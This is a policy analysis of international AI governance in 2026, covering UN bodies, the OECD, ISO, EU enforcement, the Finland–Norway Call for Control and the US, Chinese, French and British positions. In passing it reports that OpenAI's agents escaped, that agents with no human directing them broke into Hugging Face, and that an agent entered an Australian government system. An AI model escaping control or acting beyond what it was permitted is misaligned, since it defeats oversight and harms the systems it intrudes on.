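Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the dialogue had begun, but he still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency). Such an exchange would connect China to the kind of testing work that the institutes' network began without it.

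On 20 November, after Trump and Xi met again in Asia, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action on its own (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump added that the two countries would jointly introduce certain safety measures, according to AiF's *Трамп и Си условились, что ИИ нельзя пускать на самотек*. Neither report defines an incident or gives an opening date for the channel.

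Even a working channel would help only if the other side answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Codes, a convention and industrial standards

The G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, after talks known as the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which companies answer the same questions about how they apply the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first twenty organisations to take part. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

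The OECD has also published a common format for reporting AI incidents, with 29 items of information. It hosts the Global Partnership on AI, which has 46 member countries. Ramos notes that these countries must endorse the OECD's AI principles even if they had no say in writing them.

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States that ratify it report on their progress to a conference of the parties. They need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and they have some choice in how they apply it to private companies. The treaty contains no capability tests or thresholds.

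A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes most industrial standards for AI. American and Chinese experts both work on them. The best-known, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and private auditors certify companies that meet them. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025. Certification covers a company's procedures and does not measure what its models can do.

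ISO standards are voluntary, but World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. If the committee agreed on a good test for dangerous capabilities, many countries could put it into law without negotiating a new treaty.

### Can any of them examine a developer's work?

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, argued in July 2026 that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Accascina also said there was no arrangement for evaluating training runs and no shared system for reporting incidents across borders.

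The claim about staff is correct for worldwide bodies. The UN Panel has experts but no access to laboratories, while the institutes have both but answer to their own governments. The European Union is an exception, because its AI Office acts for 27 states and employs technical specialists. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the AI Act to demand documents about general-purpose models and to evaluate the models themselves, if necessary through their source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

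These powers cover models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research. They also depend on the sovereignty that EU members have transferred to a common legislature and court over several decades, and few other states would do the same for AI.

The OECD has a common format for reporting incidents and collects incidents from news reports, so Accascina's claim about incident reporting is only partly right. However, there is no body to which developers in several countries would send confidential reports.

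The table includes the EU for comparison.

| Body | Writing rules | Checking | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | None; they advise and discuss | Reviews of existing evidence | None |
| Network of institutes | Shared test methods, not binding | Joint tests; members test unreleased models by agreement | None |
| WAICO | A mandate to harmonise technical standards | None announced | None announced |
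| US–China dialogue and channel | Planned exchange of testing practices | Each side's own warnings | None |
| OECD and G7 | A voluntary code and an incident format | Companies' answers, unaudited | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding principles for states that ratify | States' reports to one another | National authorities |
| ISO and IEC | Voluntary standards | Private auditors check procedures | None, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
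| European Union | Binding law | The AI Office can evaluate models | Fines |

### Build on these bodies, or found another?

Under Accascina's own, modest proposal, the UN would set up a small evaluation unit, perhaps at its existing computing centre, and invite developers to extend to it the agreements they already have with the British and American governments. States without their own institute could then consult the unit. It could begin with models already on sale, which it could test with little more than a customer account.

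Unreleased models would be much harder to obtain. Accascina describes how the American government took Anthropic's most capable model offline and two weeks later released it to roughly a hundred institutions, all American. A government that does this is unlikely to let UN staff from China or Russia test the next model early. Developers also have reason to worry about their secrets.

The best argument for using existing bodies is that they already have staff and working practices. Institutes could refine a test together, the ISO and IEC committee could turn it into a standard, and developers could report incidents in the OECD's format for the UN Panel to analyse. None of this needs a new treaty. By contrast, WAICO requires very little of its members but was still getting started almost sixteen months after China proposed it. A new organisation would also compete with the institutes for the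 few people who can test frontier models.

But these bodies are divided along political lines. The network started without China, and WAICO started without the United States. The UN includes both, but its Panel can only advise. More fundamentally, none of these bodies has a mandate to certify national regulators the way ICAO's auditors assess aviation authorities.

Grading national laws could make it harder for these bodies to do what they already do well. Developers give the British institute access to their models partly because it is not a regulator and cannot fine them. If the network began to grade its members' laws, officials might share less, much as pilots once hesitated to report their mistakes to the FAA. The Panel would face a similar problem because governments accepted it on the understanding that it would not prescribe policy.

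Existing bodies can therefore continue to develop test methods and incident formats, but the certification of states would need a separate mandate. That need not require a whole new organisation, because an existing one could host the body that does the certifying. The FATF's secretariat works from the OECD's headquarters in Paris, but the FATF has its own members and makes its own decisions. China joined the FATF in 2007, although it has never been an OECD member.

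## Which governments and companies want a new body, and on what terms?

Only governments can give an international body the mandate to certify national regulators. Some took a first step on 21 September 2026, when Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, published a joint appeal for control of frontier AI, supported by 18 other countries and the European Commission. The United States and China, which host most frontier developers, did not sign it.

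### The Call for Control

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to adopt transparent safety procedures, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and outside evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Its signatories want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They ask UN members to build on existing arrangements and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

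This wording commits nobody to much. The signatories did not promise to make any test compulsory, which only a government can do. An institution could "enable" verification by sending inspectors, or merely by publishing test methods for others to use. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA. That comparison suggests inspectors, but the text does not mention them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The Call also does not ask for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for one earlier that month, so the political leaders asked for less than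 the company heads.

The first list had 22 names from 20 countries and the Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By the time the Dutch government published the text on 22 September, 21 countries and the Commission had signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*). The Call remains open to others. Kenya and South Africa had also signed the agreement founding China's WAICO in July, so they evidently did not see the two efforts as rivals.

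Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either, but a missing signature is weak evidence of a government's views. Two days later, for example, the French foreign minister asked for a global mechanism in stronger terms than the Call's.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years and companies would carry on in the meantime. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he would instead enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that enforcement need not wait for a treaty. But hacking laws usually require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove in the Hugging Face break-in because no person directed the agents that carried it out.

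The Call's requests about testing and incident reports soon led to another promise. Finland, other governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

### The American case against a global regulator

France held a high-level Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, during its month as the Council's president. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme of control. He had said much the same there a year earlier, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records, and again in India in February 2026. The position is therefore settled policy, not a reaction to the Call.

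Kratsios mainly argued that each country has the right to make its own rules. He said that the American people's representatives "will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", and told other countries to do the same for their own people. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* adds that he said future prosperity would come from sovereign nations, responsible companies and free people, not from a "global regulator". He also said that Washington had already worked with developers on testing new models, set up clearing houses for software vulnerabilities, and clarified how existing law applies to harmful uses.

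He also said that international meetings should help countries build their own expertise by sharing good practice, because "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). In India he had argued that bureaucratic oversight and central control would hold back AI adoption (The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*).

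The argument about legitimacy is a serious one, because voters can remove legislators who passed a bad national law but cannot remove the members of a committee in Geneva or London. However, Congress has legislated very little on AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December. Trump has argued that the country needs no new rules specific to AI.

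Other parliaments cannot simply follow the advice to do the same, because they have little control over how a company in California tests its agents. The argument about competence can also support pooling testers across countries, since few of the UN's 193 members could hire enough specialists to examine a frontier model.

The American refusal is narrower than the speeches suggest. The administration objects to a body with authority over American developers, but accepts arrangements between governments that it can leave at will. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, saw possible benefits in coordinating with allies on certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The administration also announced its incident channel with China within days of the Council meeting.

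### China's case against monopoly

Fu Cong, China's ambassador, accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead in a "quest for digital hegemony". He said that forming closed groups of countries and pressing others to buy one side's technology would split the world's technical standards and so make everyone less secure. He argued that AI was a shared asset that "should not become rich countries' and rich people's game". He called for open-source software and said technology companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*).

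At another Council debate on 24 November, Fu asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing technology. He also warned governments against defining national security too broadly and against using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)).

China has an interest in this because American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips and its companies want foreign customers for their models. Still, the complaint about dependence has some substance. Clément Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

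Fu's demands would suit a body with a wide membership that spreads technology and sets common standards, but they don't specify who would check Chinese developers. China defends each state's right to choose its technology and opposes interference in internal affairs, so it may find foreign inspectors as unwelcome as Washington does. Russia came closer to the American position on this point. Xinhua reported that Russia's deputy ambassador said states should decide on controls at national level, and that international dialogue should be between governments and by consensus.

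### France and Britain

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the September meeting. He urged countries to write common rules within the UN, strengthen supervision and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes his comparison with the early atomic age, when governments also had to regulate a technology to benefit from it and avoid the worst. He did not say whether the mechanism should carry out inspections. France already has to apply the EU's AI Act, so similarly strict global rules would add little to its obligations and would bind competitors abroad.

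Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the UN Security Council that governments "cannot outsource to private companies the first duty of government". His aims are more rigorous testing, government insight into what companies are doing, and better defences for when safeguards fail (FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Andy Burnham, the prime minister, offered Britain as an "honest broker" with good connections in Washington, Brussels, Beijing and Delhi. He wants a single set of global principles and standards, and his office told developers that it expects full visibility of new frontier models (Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*).

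Britain plans to pursue this through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for one in September.

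The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Japan, and its leaders could agree on a text without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty. But it works by consensus and has no permanent secretariat, so some other organisation would have to check whether members kept their promises. Britain would have more authority to ask other countries to accept binding duties if it had already adopted them itself.

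| Government | What it wants | What it rejects or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Call | Common standards, verification, and meetings of states when models cross thresholds | The thresholds, who verifies, and any penalty |
| United States | National regulation, shared good practice and incident warnings | Rejects a global regulator |
| China | The UN as main channel, shared access and free choice of suppliers | Rejects technology barriers; leaves open who would check its developers |
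| France | Common rules and a global mechanism under the UN | The mechanism's powers |
| Britain | One set of principles and standards, through the G20 | Whether a new body would apply them |
| Russia | Talks between governments, by consensus | Wants states to decide on controls themselves |

### What Washington already controls

The American government already decides which foreigners may use or test American models. In June 2026 it used an export-control order to take Anthropic models offline and then restored access to the most capable one only for selected American institutions.

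In February Kratsios had promised India and other partners "meaningful AI sovereignty" through American technology. "They build it; it's yours," he said of the data centres that American companies would supply (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). That can be true of a building, or of a model that a country has downloaded and runs on its own machines, but not of a model that runs on an American company's servers. A foreign bank or ministry that relied on such a model could lose access to it overnight.

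Miliband told the Council that Britain's AI Security Institute worked "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading developers. In October the Trump administration lifted its temporary block on the institute's early access to American models for testing.

These episodes show why other countries might want agreed rules. At present, a host state can cut off access for any reason. A treaty could at least specify when a government may do this, how much notice it must give, and which foreign evaluators keep their access. American officials have little reason to accept such limits unless other countries offer something in return.

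### Voluntary audits by the end of the year

The American alternative to international oversight is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) from the law firm Arnold & Porter.

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These commitments are promises to the president, and a company that misses either date would not be breaking the law.

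Even so, the accord brings American policy closer to the Call than the exchanges in New York suggested. The Call's signatories also want independent evaluation, but they disagree with Washington about whether a law should require it and whether foreigners should see the result. If the companies choose and pay their auditors, as shipowners do with classification societies, other governments will have good reason to ask who checks the auditors. An American agency could answer by publishing the standards and a summary of each audit, without giving any international body power over the companies.

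### What the companies ask for

Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for common international standards. Altman said that companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that people can monitor it and keep it safe. He wanted agreed ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure about new threats. He argued that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). In June, OpenAI had already called for an international organisation that could help slow AI development.

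Amodei began with proposals that every state might accept, such as an agreement not to use AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for a system for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, and for common tests of whether people could lose control of a model or misuse it. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) also reports that he wanted states to notify one another of incidents that affect global security. Verification is his most demanding proposal, because someone outside the host state would need access to models or data centres.

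Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred to start in the United States, with an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA. His proposal fits American policy better than Amodei's does, but it offers other countries less.

Delangue put more weight on openness. He suggested that after an incident, companies should have to share the full records of what their agents did, and he warned of an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. Such records would help defenders learn from an attack, but attackers could learn from them too, so a sharing rule would need to separate what the public sees from what goes to trusted specialists.

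Employees of AI companies have gone further than most of their employers. *Pacing the Frontier*, their July statement on tools for slowing automated AI research, is addressed to the American government rather than the UN, presumably because that government has the most power over their companies.

### Do leading firms gain from rules?

Critics have long suspected that the leading companies want rules to keep out competitors. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture regulation of the industry. Two years later David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made the same charge against Anthropic.

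The economic argument behind the charge is that a fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If testing and reporting cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $20 million would spend 25 per cent. The large company might willingly bear that cost if it made the small one give up.

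Lawmakers can avoid most of this by exempting small firms. California's Senate Bill 53 applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For those companies, the same $5 million would be less than 1 per cent of revenue. A cap on the size of training runs would hurt the leaders most, since smaller rivals could keep growing until they reached it. A licensing requirement is a greater threat to competition, because established companies already have the lawyers, safety staff and contacts with officials. Whether the charge is fair therefore depends largely on which rule a company supports.

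It is also easy to support a global rule that may never exist. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes state AI laws it considers burdensome. Anthropic endorsed Senate Bill 53 the following month, before the governor signed it. A company's record on laws that could bind it within a year is better evidence of its intentions than a speech at the United Nations. But a self-interested warning may still be correct, and OpenAI's agents did escape, whatever anyone's motives for reporting it.

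### What states without frontier developers could do

Most governments have no frontier developer in their country and no seat in the forums where others make decisions about AI. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Only seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. At the September meeting, Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned against letting "today's hesitation" become "tomorrow's catastrophe" (Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*). Liberia's ship registry gives it considerable influence at the IMO, but it has no similar advantage in AI.

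António Guterres sees the UN's yearly Dialogue as part of the solution because it gives every country a voice. Taking part does not, however, give a government power over developers. On 24 November Guterres told the Security Council that states should use the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verification, and to work towards independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

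Some middle powers want to build more themselves. Canada agreed with Norway in March, and with Finland in April, to explore shared computing capacity and work on frontier models designed for safety from the start. The Norwegian government (2026) and the Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) both call these "potential areas" of cooperation. Even a modest joint laboratory would train people who could test other countries' models.

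Developers' need for customers gives these countries more influence. If the whole EU followed the Commission, it and the other countries on the Call's first list would account for roughly a quarter of world output on 2024 figures, nearly as much as the United States. Together they could refuse to buy a frontier model for hospitals, schools or ministries unless its developer had reported serious incidents and allowed an approved evaluator to test it before release.

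Two of the Call's signatories, the Netherlands and Germany, supply essential equipment for making advanced chips. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, the other main suppliers Trager named, were not among the first signatories. The signatories could therefore disrupt chip production, but they could not organise a lasting embargo without the other suppliers. A Dutch refusal to sell machines would also immediately hurt a Dutch company.

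Washington could respond with tariffs and visa restrictions, as it did over shipping emissions, or withhold its models, as it did in June. A country that can turn to Chinese or open models has less to fear from losing American ones. Countries would also differ in how much pressure they could withstand. Kenya's economy is less than 1 per cent the size of the EU's, so if the group's influence came only from its market, Kenya would again be applying rules that richer countries had written. To keep smaller members in the group once the pressure began, the EU would need to give them a real share in choosing the conditions, and perhaps access to its testers.

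### How far does the sovereignty objection reach?

International courts have long treated consent to a treaty as a use of sovereignty. In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice described the right to enter into international engagements as "an attribute of State sovereignty". The American objection therefore has to concern how much control a state gives up, how easily it can take that control back, and who decides in the meantime, rather than international commitments as such.

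The United States voted against appointing the UN's Scientific Panel, even though an advisory body takes no powers away from states. Its concern is that a body that starts by advising may end up governing. This concern has some basis. The IMO began with technical matters and came close to charging shipowners for their emissions. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, called at the September meeting for governments to license frontier AI, although the Panel is supposed to avoid prescribing policy. But a co-chair's opinion binds nobody, and the IMO's climate vote showed that states can still stop a body when it goes further than they want. A narrow founding text would protect against this expansion better than refusing to take part.

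It is equally hard to object on these grounds to common standards that a state can opt out of. The United States has accepted such standards in aviation since 1947. Congress or a federal agency could adopt an AI standard, change it, or formally declare that American rules differ from it. American representatives would still make American law, as Kratsios demands.

Certification interferes more, because foreign officials would judge whether American law was good enough. American officials judge other countries in a similar way when the FAA rates their aviation authorities. The United States has also accepted such reviews. In 2016 the FATF gave it the lowest mark for transparency about company ownership. Congress passed a law in January 2021 requiring most companies to report their owners to the Treasury, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF's criticism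 put pressure on Washington, but American institutions made both decisions. If other countries restricted imports from a state that failed its review, they would be exercising sovereignty over their own markets.

The objection becomes much stronger when inspectors enter a laboratory, because a government cannot take back what a foreign official has seen. Consent still makes a difference. In April 1997 the Senate agreed to let international inspectors into American chemical plants when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, subject to conditions that Congress later tightened. Senators could do the same for AI if they believed that inspectors would get equal access in China.

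Other countries can also invoke sovereignty in favour of inspection. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. An agent built in San Francisco that enters an Australian government system also weakens Australia's control over its own affairs. The word "knowingly" limits the argument, since the American government probably did not know what the agents were doing. After several such incidents, a government would find it harder to plead ignorance, particularly if it had refused inspections.

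The objection is most convincing when it concerns limits on development. A state that accepted a cap on training would give up some economic and military advantage, possibly for decades, and would have to trust checks that do not yet work well. If other countries could tighten the cap by majority vote, its voters would have no remedy. A veto for the main host states would answer that complaint, but other countries would resent it.

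A right to withdraw would restore control to each parliament, but it would weaken the limit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to leave on three months' notice. If an AI treaty had the same clause, a state with 100,000 H100 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations about four months after announcing its withdrawal.
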